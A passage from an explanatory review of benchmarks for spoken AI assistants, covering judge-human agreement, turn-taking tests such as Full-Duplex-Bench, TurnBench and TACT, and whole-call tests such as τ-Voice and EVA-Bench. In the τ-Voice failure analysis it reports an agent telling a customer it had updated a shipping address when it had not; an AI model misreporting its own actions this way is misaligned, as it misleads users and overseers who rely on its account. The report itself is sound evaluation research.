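GPT-4o's absence from the human ratings matters little for first place on the joint score, because it spoke at so few openings that people would have to give its replies an average of about 94 for it to lead. But nobody has checked its lead on conditional quality against human ratings, and GPT-4o was one of its own judges. Removing its own grades lowers its average from 76.5 to 71.8, which is still the highest.

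Xie and colleagues point out the VITA-1.5 discrepancy without explaining it. It looks like a failure that the judges share, and probably not the leniency of one judge, because VITA-1.5 keeps its rank whichever judge is left out. The human average is also close to the 12.49 that VITA-1.5 received in the first version, so its apparent improvement between versions may partly reflect more generous grading. But the replies and prompts also changed, so the match could be a coincidence.

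### Why narrower questions are easier to judge

Model judges have agreed better with people when the question was more specific. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that handle customer-service calls, using a separate judge for each of four questions. Two linguists labelled 63 samples for each question. The table gives agreement as κ, which is 0 at chance and 1 when perfect.

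| Question for the judge | Judge and linguist | Linguist and linguist |
|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant stick to its instructions and the facts it had? | 0.836 | 0.740 |
| Did it move the conversation forward without repetition? | 0.845 | 0.769 |
| Were its turns short enough to follow by ear? | 0.823 | 0.825 |
| Did the audio contain the right words, especially names, codes and amounts? | 0.777 | 0.754 |

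The judges agreed with the linguists about as well as the linguists agreed with each other. For the first three questions, this is partly because the linguists could see three candidate judges' outputs while they worked. Bogavelli and colleagues allowed this because annotators struggled to find subtle mistakes in long transcripts. For the fourth question, the linguists had only the recording and the intended text, so its κ of 0.777 is the lowest of the four but also the most trustworthy.

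These figures aren't directly comparable with SocialOmni's correlation of 0.619, because κ is a different measure and the conversations are different. But there are good reasons to expect more agreement on narrow questions. To judge whether the assistant stuck to the facts, the model looks for five listed faults, such as stating a fee that differs from the one in the database. It can find evidence of each fault in the transcript, and it grades each from 1 to 3, where 1 means that the mistake could seriously affect the caller. SocialOmni's judges have to weigh relevance, role, coherence and naturalness in a single score, so two judges could notice the same flaws in a reply and still grade it differently.

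For Maya's question about the Thai place, "Was this a good reply?" could similarly become "Did it name a dish without peanuts?", "Did it answer the person who asked?" and "Did it take more than two sentences?"

A list of faults covers only what its designers thought of, so a reply could pass all three of those checks and still sound impatient. Some of the narrower questions also leave room for opinion. When the linguists' labels for moving the conversation forward were reduced to pass or fail, their agreement with each other was only 0.553. Even perfect agreement about a fault doesn't show how much users mind it.

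### Better replies or better turn-taking?

To find out what users mind, researchers need to ask people who have taken part in a conversation. Wei, Shuster and colleagues did this with typed role-play in *Multi-Party Chat* (2023). Each volunteer played a character in a fantasy setting, such as a tavern, while models played two others. The volunteer tagged faults in the models' messages as they arrived and rated the whole conversation out of 5 at the end.

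Wei and colleagues combined two ways of choosing the next speaker with two ways of writing the message. They chose the speaker either at random or with a model trained to predict who would speak next. They generated the message with either the best earlier model for this game or a new one trained on group conversations.

| | Earlier message model | New message model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating (out of 5) | 2.5 | 3.8 |
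| Consistent messages | 28.1% | 55.8% |
| Engaging messages | 23.9% | 31.6% |
| Messages with a mistaken identity | 25.5% | 2.2% |
| Contradictory messages | 8.8% | 4.9% |

The better message model clearly improved the conversations, but the trained turn-taking model did not clearly beat picking the next speaker at random. Wei and colleagues suggest that who speaks next may hardly matter in open-ended chat, as long as the message makes sense.

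Timing may still matter a lot in speech, where, unlike in typed chat, people can talk over each other and have to stop talking to let someone else in. The volunteers also never experienced really good turn-taking, because the trained model predicted the next speaker correctly only 54% of the time, against 33% for guessing.

The gain in response quality may also come partly from a better grasp of who the participants were. The largest relative improvement was in mistaken identity, where a character speaks as if it were someone else. Avoiding that error is different from recognising a voice, but both involve keeping track of the participants. A single rating of the message can unintentionally combine the "who" and "how" axes.

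### Waiting and being interrupted

In speech, people do mind long delays. Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, had 54 people talk with nine characters in virtual reality, including a shop clerk and a hotel receptionist. The characters all used the same language model but waited 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds before answering. At the end, participants chose the character they liked most and the one they liked least:

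| Delay | Liked most | Liked least |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 31 | 9 |
| 4 seconds | 12 | 12 |
| 6.5 seconds | 11 | 33 |

If delay had made no difference, each number would be about 18. Slower characters also seemed less competent and less engaging, even though the same model wrote all the replies, so competence ratings partly measure speed.

Delay affected these broader impressions much less than it affected perceived speed. Once the other factors were set aside, it accounted for 42% of the variation in ratings of speed, but only 11% for engagement and 6.5% for competence. When nothing filled the wait, the difference between 1.5 and 4 seconds was statistically clear only for perceived speed. Ratings of competence and willingness to talk again differed clearly only between 1.5 and 6.5 seconds.

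Some characters filled the wait with a thinking gesture and a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see". This made the two longer delays seem shorter but didn't clearly improve the other ratings. A loading icon with a sound had no clear benefit.

The study can't show whether people would notice if response delays fell from 1.5 seconds to the fraction of a second typical of human conversation. Participants pressed a button to speak, so the characters never had to detect whether someone had finished. Most participants were young, with an average age of 22.

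A system can also start talking before its full answer is ready. In *Thinking While Speaking*, Srinivas, Englhardt and colleagues (2025) paired a small, fast model that speaks to the user with a large, slow one that looks things up and passes it facts. If asked about the Thai place, the small model might say that it is checking the menu, then name a dish as soon as the larger model finds one. On benchmark questions, the pair's accuracy came within 6.3% of the larger model's. In live conversations, 18 people ranked the system about level with frontier models overall and rated it significantly more responsive. Users may accept slightly weaker answers in return for speed, although a moderate difference in overall preference could easily go undetected with so few people.

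*Everything Counts* (2025), a study of conversations with voice agents, describes earlier research in which users became frustrated when an assistant started a new turn while they were still talking. It also lists delayed responses among the disruptions that researchers have observed with robots.

People may object to an uninvited remark even when it is correct. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that joins video meetings, follows a shared document, and corrects factual mistakes the group misses. In live sessions with 23 people, 163 of its 164 contributions were at least partly correct, and it waited for a gap before speaking. But when asked to choose, participants preferred a version that raised its hand and waited for permission. They also liked being able to check its claims, and 21 of the 23 preferred to see the source on screen.

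### Mistakes that users may not notice

Users can easily tell when an assistant is slow, but they may not know who it thinks is speaking. In *Fast Multi-Party Open-Ended Conversation with a Social Robot*, Abbo, Pinto-Bernal and colleagues (2025) had 30 people talk in pairs with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. In group conversation, the robot's voice recognition identified the speaker correctly for only 18.4% of utterances and usually gave no answer. Its face recognition was right 80% of the time. Yet 22 of the 30 participants answered yes when asked whether the robot had consistently identified the correct speaker.

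Furhat also chose the right person to address less often in group conversation (79.3% of the time) than when it held a separate conversation with each participant (92.6%). But 20 people felt a sense of social presence in the group, compared with 15 in the separate conversations. That difference could be due to chance, and the two settings differed in many other ways. The kind of mistake may also partly explain the higher number, because Furhat often went wrong by trying to include both people in one reply. People reported interruptions about equally often, 18 in the group and 17 in the separate conversations.

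Including someone unnecessarily is usually harmless, but crediting a person with someone else's words may not be. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) points out that a missing word leaves a gap in a record, while a misattributed one can attach a preference or commitment to the wrong person. For example, an assistant that misses Maya's allergy may still ask about allergies before recommending a dish, but if it has recorded the allergy under Tom's name, it may treat the question as already answered.

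*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants shared by several people, found reports from homes, care settings and shared vehicles of assistants using one person's history to personalise answers for another. The review doesn't measure how often such problems happen or how much they bother people.

### What the ratings imply for weights

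None of these studies provides weights for a total score. To fit weights by regression, as in PARADISE, a tester would need ratings of conversations in which attribution, timing and reply quality varied independently. Wei and colleagues varied turn-taking and message quality but not voice recognition, while Maslych and colleagues varied only the delay and what filled it. A study could have the same people try all eight combinations of good and poor attribution, timing and reply quality.

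The results suggest that a score probably shouldn't penalize delay at a fixed rate per second, because an extra wait that hardly affects people's opinion of an assistant at first can lower it noticeably later. Interruptions and missed openings need separate penalties. The preference for hand-raising suggests that in meetings an uninvited remark may bother people more than a short wait, but SocialOmni's joint score doesn't penalize such remarks.

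Satisfaction ratings are least suitable for weighting speaker attribution, because people don't mark an assistant down for mistakes they haven't noticed. Setting a minimum score for attribution would be safer. The ratings would also reflect more of these mistakes if participants were asked to check the assistant's record of who said what before rating the assistant.

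## Live tests of timing

Live tests play sound into a running system and record what it says and when. They can therefore measure how long the system takes to reply and whether it stops when someone cuts in, which SocialOmni's fixed clips can't. Their results show that timing involves several abilities, and that a system can be nearly perfect at one and very poor at another.

### How Full-Duplex-Bench works

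*Full-Duplex-Bench* (Lin, Lian and colleagues, 2025) introduces a live test that many later papers reuse. The test streams a recording of a user to the system as if it were live speech, and records the system's output on the same clock. A speech recogniser then timestamps each word the system said.

The main measure is the take-over rate, the share of clips in which the system takes the turn. Anything it says counts as taking the turn unless it is a backchannel, which the test defines as less than a second of speech with fewer than two words. Whether a high rate is good depends on what the user is doing:

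| Test | What the user does | Clips | Desired take-over rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Stops briefly, then continues | 353 | Low |
| Backchannels | Talks at length while the system listens | 55 | Low |
| Turn ends | Finishes speaking | 119 | High |
| Interruptions | Breaks in with a new request | 200 | High |

For backchannels, the test also compares the system's timing with that of people who heard the same recordings and said "hmm" or "yes" wherever it felt natural. For interruptions, GPT-4o grades the reply from 0 to 5.

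The benchmark measures delay from the end of the user's speech to the start of the reply, but only in clips where the system takes over. As with conditional quality, missed turns don't count against the average. *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* (2026) also notes that a reply that starts before the user has finished counts as a delay of zero. A system that talks over people can therefore appear very fast.

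### Why constant talking can score well

A system that took every opportunity to talk would have a take-over rate of 100% on all four tests. That is the best possible result for turn ends and interruptions, and the worst possible for pauses and backchannels. Moshi came close to this in the original results, which are below, with pauses from real conversations:

| System | Takes over at pauses | Takes over at turn ends | Takes over after interruptions | Reply after interruption (0 to 5) |
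|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 98.0% | 94.1% | 100% | 0.77 |
| dGSLM | 93.5% | 97.5% | 91.7% | 0.20 |
| Freeze-Omni | 48.1% | 33.6% | 86.7% | 3.62 |
| Gemini Live | 31.0% | 65.5% | 89.1% | 3.38 |

A model's takeover rate at turn ends is hard to interpret without its rate at pauses. Gemini Live took over about twice as often at turn ends as at pauses, so it partly distinguished the two. Moshi and dGSLM took over at nearly all of both, so their high rates at turn ends are not evidence that they can detect when a speaker has finished. Freeze-Omni took over more often at pauses than at turn ends. These comparisons are rough because the pauses and turn ends come from different clips.

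A newer model shows the same imbalance. *D2* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) converts models that take one turn at a time into full-duplex ones. Its summary of the results highlights that one of these, Qwen3-Omni-D2, took 99.2% of turns and responded to 99.5% of interruptions. The full table shows that the model also started talking at nearly 79% of pauses. This appears as a score of 21.3%, because the paper subtracts the take-over rate from 100 so that higher is better.

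In the table below, the last two columns are averages of the published scores, and the first row is a hypothetical system that always talks.

| System | Turn ends | Interruptions | Pauses | Average delay at turn ends | Mean of all three | Mean of turn ends and pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always talks | 100% | 100% | 0% | – | 67% | 50% |
| Qwen3-Omni-D2 | 99.2% | 99.5% | 21.3% | 0.52 s | 73% | 60% |
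| LLaMA-Omni 2-D2 | 100% | 99.5% | 74.5% | 0.75 s | 91% | 87% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 75.6% | 94.5% | 91.2% | 1.92 s | 87% | 83% |
| Moshi | 100% | 89.5% | 0% | 0.62 s | 63% | 50% |
| Freeze-Omni | 34.5% | 98.5% | 69.4% | 0.29 s | 67% | 52% |

The mean of all three test scores favours talkative systems, because taking the turn is correct in two of the tests. A system that always talks gets 67%, and one that never talks gets 33%. Averaging only the scores for turn ends and pauses gives both systems 50%.

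Freeze-Omni has the shortest average delay in the table, but that average covers only the third of turns it took. Delays also vary between papers using the same benchmark, so it is safest to compare them within a single paper. Freeze-Omni averaged 0.95 seconds in the original results, and Moshi's average delay after an interruption was 0.26 seconds there but 1.23 seconds in the *D2* results.

Chang and colleagues also changed how much audio the model receives before each decision. Increasing it from 80 to 1,040 milliseconds raised Qwen3-Omni-D2's pause score from 21.3% to 61.6%, but also raised its delay from 0.52 to 1.38 seconds. Waiting longer seems to have helped, but LLaMA-Omni 2-D2 scored 74.5% with only 100 milliseconds of audio per decision. However, LLaMA-Omni 2-D2 scored about half as well as Qwen3-Omni-D2 on a separate test of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, so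 a buyer might still prefer Qwen3-Omni-D2 even though it interrupts more.

### Speech while the system is talking

Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5*, added four situations in which someone speaks while the system is already talking. The user interrupts, makes a backchannel, or says something to another person, or a different voice speaks in the background. The system should answer the interruption and carry on in the other three cases. GPT-4o reads a transcript and decides which it did:

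| Desired behaviour | GPT-4o Realtime | Freeze-Omni | Gemini Live | Nova Sonic | Moshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an interruption | 78% | 72% | 33% | 24% | 50% |
| Carries on after a backchannel | 70% | 80% | 93% | 98% | 6% |
| Carries on when the user addresses someone else | 2% | 25% | 99% | 90% | 19% |
| Carries on over background speech | 4% | 25% | 30% | 98% | 7% |

GPT-4o Realtime and Amazon's Nova Sonic have opposite faults. GPT-4o Realtime stopped talking an average of 0.23 seconds after an interruption began, but it answered 91% of remarks meant for someone else and 93% of background speech. Nova Sonic ignored nearly all background speech but talked through 71% of interruptions.

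Averaging the four rows would favour systems that ignore people, the opposite of the first benchmark's bias. A system that never responded to anything said while it was speaking would average 75%, close to Nova Sonic's 78% and about twice GPT-4o Realtime's 39%.

A high take-over rate also doesn't mean that the system did anything useful with the turn. Moshi took over after every interruption in the first benchmark, but its replies averaged only 0.77 out of 5. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) checks first whether the system acts at the right moment, then whether its later behaviour fits. For example, a system that waits through Tom's pause should afterwards take account of everything he said. The second rate is calculated only over cases that passed the first step, so multiplying the two rates gives the exact share of cases that passed both. The paper found that follow-through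 was weak across 14 models.

### TurnBench's stricter definitions

Different tests can label the same sound differently. Under the rules of Full-Duplex-Bench, a listener who says "yeah, totally" has taken the turn, because the phrase has two words. Jiang and colleagues argue that such definitions make results hard to compare, and base those in TurnBench on research into human conversation:

- A turn ends when the other speaker takes over. If the same speaker continues, the silence was a pause.
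- A backchannel can be any length, as long as it doesn't claim the turn.
- An interruption takes the turn at a point where a change of speaker wasn't due.

Three annotators labelled the recordings, and a label counts only if at least two of them agreed on the type of event and on its timing to within 0.2 seconds. The test leaves out failed interruptions, which no system could recognise at the start.

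Most of the 14 systems are detectors, which mark turn ends or interruptions but don't converse. Recall is the share of events that a system finds within three seconds. For turn ends, the false-positive rate is the share of pauses that wrongly trigger the system. For interruptions, it is the share of backchannels and other noises that wrongly trigger it. Delays are medians.

| System | Turn ends: recall | False positives | Delay | Interruptions: recall | False positives | Delay |
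|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAP | 0.845 | 0.055 | 368 ms | 0.945 | 0.107 | 994 ms |
| OpenAI, silence only | 0.955 | 0.525 | 282 ms | 0.990 | 0.458 | 184 ms |
| OpenAI, silence and meaning | 0.303 | 0.018 | 793 ms | 0.484 | 0.271 | 196 ms |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 0.657 | 0.022 | 1,234 ms | – | – | – |
| Moshi | 0.233 | 0.044 | 702 ms | – | – | – |

Voice activity projection (VAP) continuously predicts when each person will speak next. It had the highest recall for both turn ends and interruptions among the systems that met the limit on false positives. OpenAI's silence-only detector found more turn ends, but it also triggered at over half the pauses. The simple pause rules that rivalled most models on SocialOmni have the same weakness.

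VAP is still slower than people at turn ends. Excluding interruptions, the median listener in these recordings started speaking 151 milliseconds before the other person's turn ended. VAP reacted 368 milliseconds after the turn ended, and an assistant using it would then need time to produce a reply.

Its delay of nearly a second on interruptions is easier to excuse, because people who were interrupted kept talking for a median of 1.48 seconds. Faster detectors were less accurate. OpenAI's silence-only detector reacted in 184 milliseconds but triggered on nearly half the backchannels and noises, while SmartTurn v3 reacted in 159 milliseconds but found only about 11% of interruptions.

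Every system that detects interruptions had more false positives in casual conversation, where backchannels are most frequent, than in arguments. VAP's false positive rate was 0.13 in casual conversation and 0.09 in arguments, so a test made up mostly of arguments would make it look more reliable.

Moshi's false-positive rate of only 0.044 here seems to contradict the earlier tests, since it took over at 98% of real pauses in Full-Duplex-Bench. One reason is that Jiang and colleagues stream whole conversations, averaging about 12 minutes, and Moshi gradually falls silent during long sessions. They also count only the moments when a model starts speaking, so a model that is already talking when a pause begins and keeps talking gets no false positive.

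### When silence is the right answer

The tests described so far treat a reply after a finished turn as right and one during a pause within a turn as wrong. *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) argues that the best timing depends on what the speaker wants. A rhetorical question may need no answer, a difficult one may deserve a few seconds of thought, and "mm-hmm" often belongs in the middle of someone's turn.

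The TACT benchmark has 9,728 moments from two-person exchanges. Annotators and a language model sort these moments into six intents, such as wanting an immediate answer or holding the floor. For each intent, the benchmark estimates when people would start speaking and how often they would say nothing. Annotators considered silence acceptable 5% of the time when the speaker wanted an immediate answer and 90% when the speaker was holding the floor.

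The timing score compares this human pattern with the moment when the system started speaking:

penalty = ∫ *w*(*t*) × (*P*(*t*) − *S*(*t*))² d*t*

*P*(*t*) is the share of people who would have started by time *t*. *S*(*t*) is 0 before the system starts and 1 afterwards. The weight *w*(*t*) is larger at times when people with that intent usually get a response. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the penalty to the total weight, so higher is better.

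Suppose that a third of people would start replying after one second, a third after two and a third after three, and that every moment has a weight of 1. A system that starts after two seconds gets a penalty of (1/3)² for the second before it starts and (1/3)² for the second after, or 0.22 in total. The penalty is 0.56 for starting after one or three seconds and 2.56 for starting after five, so a slightly late reply gets a much smaller penalty than a very late one.

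The overall score also covers the length of replies and how badly they overlap with the user's speech. The best system, gpt-realtime-2, scored 0.47, while people scored 0.86 and a system that never responded scored 0.18. People replied within a second to 78% of turns that called for an immediate answer but only 7% of rhetorical ones. Moshi replied that quickly to at least 95% of turns, whatever the speaker wanted. Systems were also too slow to backchannel. When the speaker invited a backchannel, people started it during the turn 63% of the time, while no system did so more than 14% of the time.

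Shamsaie and Modarressi also gave systems a profile of each speaker's habits, such as how long that person tends to pause. Swapping a speaker's profile for that of someone with opposite habits hardly changed any system's timing, although people adjust to the person they are talking to.

TACT's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with those of human judges, compared with 0.46 for a combination of the Full-Duplex-Bench measures. Taking intent into account but keeping the right-or-wrong scoring gave 0.62, so the gradual penalty appears to help too.

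The annotators saw how the real conversation continued, so some of their labels may depend on information that a listener wouldn't have had. The human score of 0.86 also isn't an upper limit, because a system could outscore people by replying with unnaturally regular timing. Shamsaie and Modarressi prove that a system scores highest when its timing varies exactly as people's does, but their proof is about comparing whole distributions, while the published scores come from single replies. In the example above, people would average a penalty of 0.44, twice that of a system that always waits two seconds.

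Shamsaie and Modarressi also report that Moshi dropped from second place on the combined Full-Duplex-Bench score to tenth on TACT. However, they created that combined score themselves. Lin and colleagues had published the measures separately, and Moshi's poor result on pauses was already clear. The drop is therefore stronger evidence against merging the measures than against the measures themselves.

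### Comparing systems with what a person did

*People Making Conversation* (Bastani and Modarressi, 2026) uses a simpler standard, which is what the listener did in the real conversation. The two papers come from the same company and share an author, so they aren't fully independent. Bastani and Modarressi select 427 pauses and 482 turn ends from 176 casual conversations, and test systems on 300 of each. Each system receives the conversation up to the selected point, then the speaker's continuing audio in real time.

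At every selected pause, the listener didn't take the turn and the speaker went on. The systems did this:

| System | Stayed silent | Spoke during the pause | Spoke after the person resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 39% | 29% | 30% |
| PersonaPlex | 22% | 34% | 38% |
| GPT Realtime, replying after 0.3 s of silence | 1% | 26% | 72% |
| GPT Realtime, replying after 0.5 s of silence | 2% | 17% | 81% |
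| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| Grok Voice | 0% | 7% | 86% |

The rows don't all add up to 100%, partly because some systems made sounds without words or produced no audio.

Grok Voice was slow to reply, so it looks best if only speech during the pause counts as a mistake. Its first words came a median of 3.9 seconds after the pause began, while the median pause lasted 0.97 seconds. It usually still replied, speaking over the person who had resumed.

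This may also explain part of Gemini's good result on TurnBench, which ignores anything a model says after a pause has ended. Gemini's median delay there is 1.23 seconds, longer than most of the pauses, so many of its unwanted replies could have come too late to count. A test should also record whether the system speaks soon after the user resumes.

These results depend on the whole setup, including software outside the language model. In the hosted services, that software triggered a reply after a set period of silence. Using OpenAI's detector that also considers meaning hardly changed how often GPT Realtime stayed silent. With that detector, GPT Realtime produced no words at 5% of the 173 pauses where the two detectors can be compared, and at 88% it spoke after the person had resumed talking.

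Timing also includes how long a system speaks. When a turn ended, Grok Voice's typical reply lasted 1.4 times as long as the person's. The ratio was over three for GPT Realtime and Gemini and nearly eight for PersonaPlex, though the PersonaPlex figure is unreliable because faults in the test software could make its replies seem longer.

One person's behaviour is a concrete standard but may be too narrow, because another listener might reasonably have spoken at the same moment. The study doesn't measure how much people differ. Reviewers also heard a backchannel in 7 of 20 pauses labelled silent. GPT-4o helped select pauses that a system could easily mistake for the end of a turn, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use.

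### Adding video and background sounds

People also use gestures and gaze to judge when to speak. *VideoFDB* (Mazumdar, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on this with 237 clips from two-person video calls, each centred on a cue such as looking away to think, laughing, or interrupting with a gesture. It streams one person's sound and video to a system and checks whether the system's timing fits the cue.

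People's timing was appropriate in 90% of cases, compared with 73% for the best model, MiniCPM-o 4.5. Removing the video changed the models' scores little. Five of the seven models scored 1 to 5 percentage points higher without it. OpenAI's gpt-realtime scored 5 points lower but replied about a second sooner, and MiniCPM-o 4.5 scored about the same. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the results show no sign that the models use video to improve their timing.

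One cause may be that most models receive only one video frame per second, while many cues last only a second or two. More frames didn't solve the problem for MiniCPM-o 4.5, which did best at two frames per second and had become much less coherent in its speech by ten.

*OmniInteract* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that watch and listen to an ongoing activity. Its 250 videos contain 1,430 points at which the assistant should respond. Some follow a spoken question, while others depend on something that happens later, such as a sound or the next step of a task. Each point has a target answer, the earliest time at which that answer is valid, and a deadline for starting to respond.

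The main score combines the quality and timing of answers and penalises unwanted output. The best system scored 0.368 out of 1 overall. On the 368 points where the assistant had to monitor a task and keep speaking up as it progressed, the best score was 0.052. These combined scores don't show whether quality or timing was the greater problem.

Lu and colleagues also found that MiniCPM-o 4.5 was much worse at mathematical reasoning when it had to listen and speak at the same time. A model that answers well about a finished clip may therefore answer less well in a live conversation.

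### Most tests have only two speakers

Live tests reveal delays, failures to stop and changes over a long session, which SocialOmni's fixed clips miss. But when a live test uses a recorded user, the recording can't react to the system. If the assistant cuts Tom off, the recording carries on, whereas the real Tom might stop, repeat himself or complain.

These tests also barely measure speaker attribution. TurnBench, *People Making Conversation* and *VideoFDB* all use two-person conversations. When a system replaces one person, it hears only the other, so it never has to work out who is speaking. TACT takes 768 of its moments from meetings but reduces them to exchanges between two people.

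The background-speech test in Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5 comes closer, because the system has to ignore a second voice. But that voice is quieter and more muffled than the user's, so a system could pass by ignoring quiet sounds. A harder test would make both voices equally loud and vary only who was speaking and to whom. The group conversations by Ma and colleagues include several speakers, but a system can reply promptly and correctly without knowing who spoke, unless the answer depends on the speaker, as it does when Maya asks what she can eat.

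## Tests of whole conversations: finishing the task and conversing well

Tests of whole conversations check whether people get what they asked for and whether the system starts and stops speaking at the right moments. Live timing tests check only the timing. In a whole-conversation test, the system gets a job, such as rebooking a flight over the phone, and software tools for looking up and changing records. Developers call such a system a voice agent.

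### How τ-Voice tests a phone call

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns 278 customer-service tasks from a text benchmark into phone calls. Of these, 114 are calls to a shop, 114 to a phone company and 50 to an airline. In one call, a customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address.

GPT-4.1 writes the simulated customer's lines, a synthesiser speaks them, and the test adds noise and telephone distortion. The two sides exchange audio in steps of 200 milliseconds, so they can talk over each other. Every two seconds, a language model decides whether the customer should interrupt or make a backchannel. The agents' software measures time by the audio it has received, so pausing the simulation while the customer's model runs adds no silence to the call.

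After the call, the test compares the company's database with the state that correct handling would have produced. An agent that promises an exchange but never records it fails. A language model also checks whether the agent gave the customer any information the task required.

Clean calls have no background noise, and the customers have American accents and never interrupt. Realistic calls add other accents, noise, gaps in the audio, coughs, backchannels, interruptions and remarks the customer makes to other people.

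| System | Text | Clean voice | Realistic voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | – | – |
| xAI | – | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI | – | 49% | 35% |
| Google | – | 31% | 26% |

Much of the gap between 85% and 51% could come from weaker reasoning rather than from speech. GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers, while GPT-4.1 doesn't, and xAI's voice agent nearly matched GPT-4.1 in clean calls. On the phone company's tasks, the voice agent scored 58%, against 34% for GPT-4.1 in text. Measuring the effect of speech itself would require running the same language model in text and by voice.

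### Three agents with different faults

Ray and colleagues also scored how each agent conversed in the realistic calls:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Delay | Responsiveness | Interruption rate | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 35% | 0.90 s | 100% | 14% | 6% |
| xAI | 38% | 1.15 s | 83% | 84% | 57% |
| Google | 26% | 1.14 s | 69% | 21% | 54% |

Responsiveness is the average of how often the agent answers the customer and how often it stops when the customer cuts in. Selectivity is how often the agent ignores backchannels, coughs and remarks to someone else. The interruption rate is the number of times the agent cuts in per customer turn.

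OpenAI's agent was fast and reliable but reacted to almost every sound. GPT-4o Realtime had a similar fault in Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5. xAI's agent completed slightly more tasks but interrupted the customer nearly once per turn.

Some of these scores combine separate measurements and can hide the actual fault. Google's 69% responsiveness score is an average of two rates, one for answering the customer's turns and one for stopping when the customer cuts in. The paper interprets the score as a failure to answer nearly a third of the customer's turns, but the agent may instead have failed to stop when the customer cut in, which would need a different fix.

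xAI's high task score also doesn't show that interruptions are harmless. When an agent cuts in, the simulated customer stops talking after about a second. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that it is more patient than a real customer and has a perfect memory. A person might lose track of a half-finished order number, or hang up.

### The effects of noise, accents and turn-taking

Ray and colleagues added realistic conditions to the shop's calls one at a time to separate their effects. The turn-taking condition includes interruptions, backchannels, coughs and remarks to other people.

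| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| Noise added | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| Accents added | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| Turn-taking added | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| All three added | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Accents lowered scores the most on average, mainly because they lowered xAI's by 18 points. For Google and OpenAI, turn-taking lowered the score by about 12 points on average and accents by only about 6. The average across all three agents is therefore a poor guide for someone choosing between those two.

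With 114 tasks, a difference between two conditions has to be roughly 12 points to be distinguishable from chance, or somewhat less because both conditions use the same tasks. xAI's drop with accents and OpenAI's 14-point drop with turn-taking are large enough, but xAI's 4-point improvement with turn-taking is too small.

Bogavelli and colleagues point out another weakness in the accent result: τ-Voice changes the customer's personality along with the accent. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, lists the personas in its own version of the test in *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. The more varied group of five includes a woman in her eighties who needs help with technology and a man whose voice seems to come from far away. An agent could do worse with either for reasons other than accent.

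### Why 91 calls failed

Two raters reviewed 91 failed calls and labelled the first serious error in each. The calls came from two sets of tasks. The first set contained tasks that two text models solved but most voice agents failed even in clean calls. The second contained tasks that most voice agents solved in clean calls but failed in realistic ones.

| First serious error | Failed in clean calls | Failed in realistic calls |
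|---|---|---|
| Agent reasoned badly | 13 | 16 |
| Agent misheard | 10 | 16 |
| Agent made something up | 6 | 6 |
| Agent missed a turn or stopped responding | 1 | 4 |
| Agent ran out of time | 4 | 1 |
| Simulated customer made a mistake | 9 | 5 |

The agent was at fault in 77 of the 91 calls. Bad reasoning caused 29 of these failures and mishearing caused 26, while only five began with a missed turn or a failure to respond. These counts may understate the effect of timing, because an agent that interrupts and misses part of a name could be counted in the table as mishearing. Most agents failed these tasks, so the proportions may differ in ordinary calls.

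The most common obstacle was confirming the customer's identity. Agents often misheard names and email addresses, even when the customer spelled them out. *bench advancing agent benchmarking to knowledge and voice*, from Sierra, the company that developed τ-Voice, explains that when this step fails, everything after it fails too. A test of separate clips would record only a transcription error, while a test of the whole call also records that the exchange never happened.

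Some failures would be hard to detect from the conversation alone. One agent said it had updated the customer's shipping address when it had not. A model judge reading only the transcript could have given this reply full marks.

Anyone who wants to know which tasks defeat every agent can check, because Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau-Voice* provides 8,382 individual results from six systems.

### How much newer agents have improved

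According to Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, the best agent's score rose from 30% for an OpenAI model from August 2025 to 67% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026. Sierra attributes the latest jump to adding explicit reasoning, which supports the idea that speech was only part of the problem.

But the scores depend on who runs the test. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that Artificial Analysis scored the same xAI model at 52.1%. The order of other models changes too. Doolpa's *xAI Launches grok-voice-think-fast-1.0* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at 43.8% and GPT-Realtime-1.5 at 35.3% on the April leaderboard, whereas Artificial Analysis puts them almost level, at 37.7% and 38.8%.

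The highest score is now close to 80%. Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the Chinese edition of its speech leaderboard, lists Phonic 1 at 79.9%, GPT-Live-1 with the Astra model at 74.5%, and Grok Voice 3.0 at 71.6%. The company has moved to a second version of τ-Voice, with 150 tasks and a different simulated customer, and warns that scores from the two versions aren't comparable. GPT-Live-1 also received instructions that other models didn't get.

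### Passing every part in EVA-Bench

τ-Voice counts a task as complete even if the agent spoke over the customer throughout. EVA-Bench adds separate requirements for accuracy and for the customer's experience. Bogavelli and colleagues wrote 213 scenarios in which simulated callers contact an airline, a healthcare employer's personnel office or an IT help desk. The simulated callers sometimes strayed from their instructions, so the test checks each call and reruns faulty ones. In a check of four systems, this affected 12% of calls.

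A call passes on accuracy or experience only if it reaches the pass mark on all three parts of that score:

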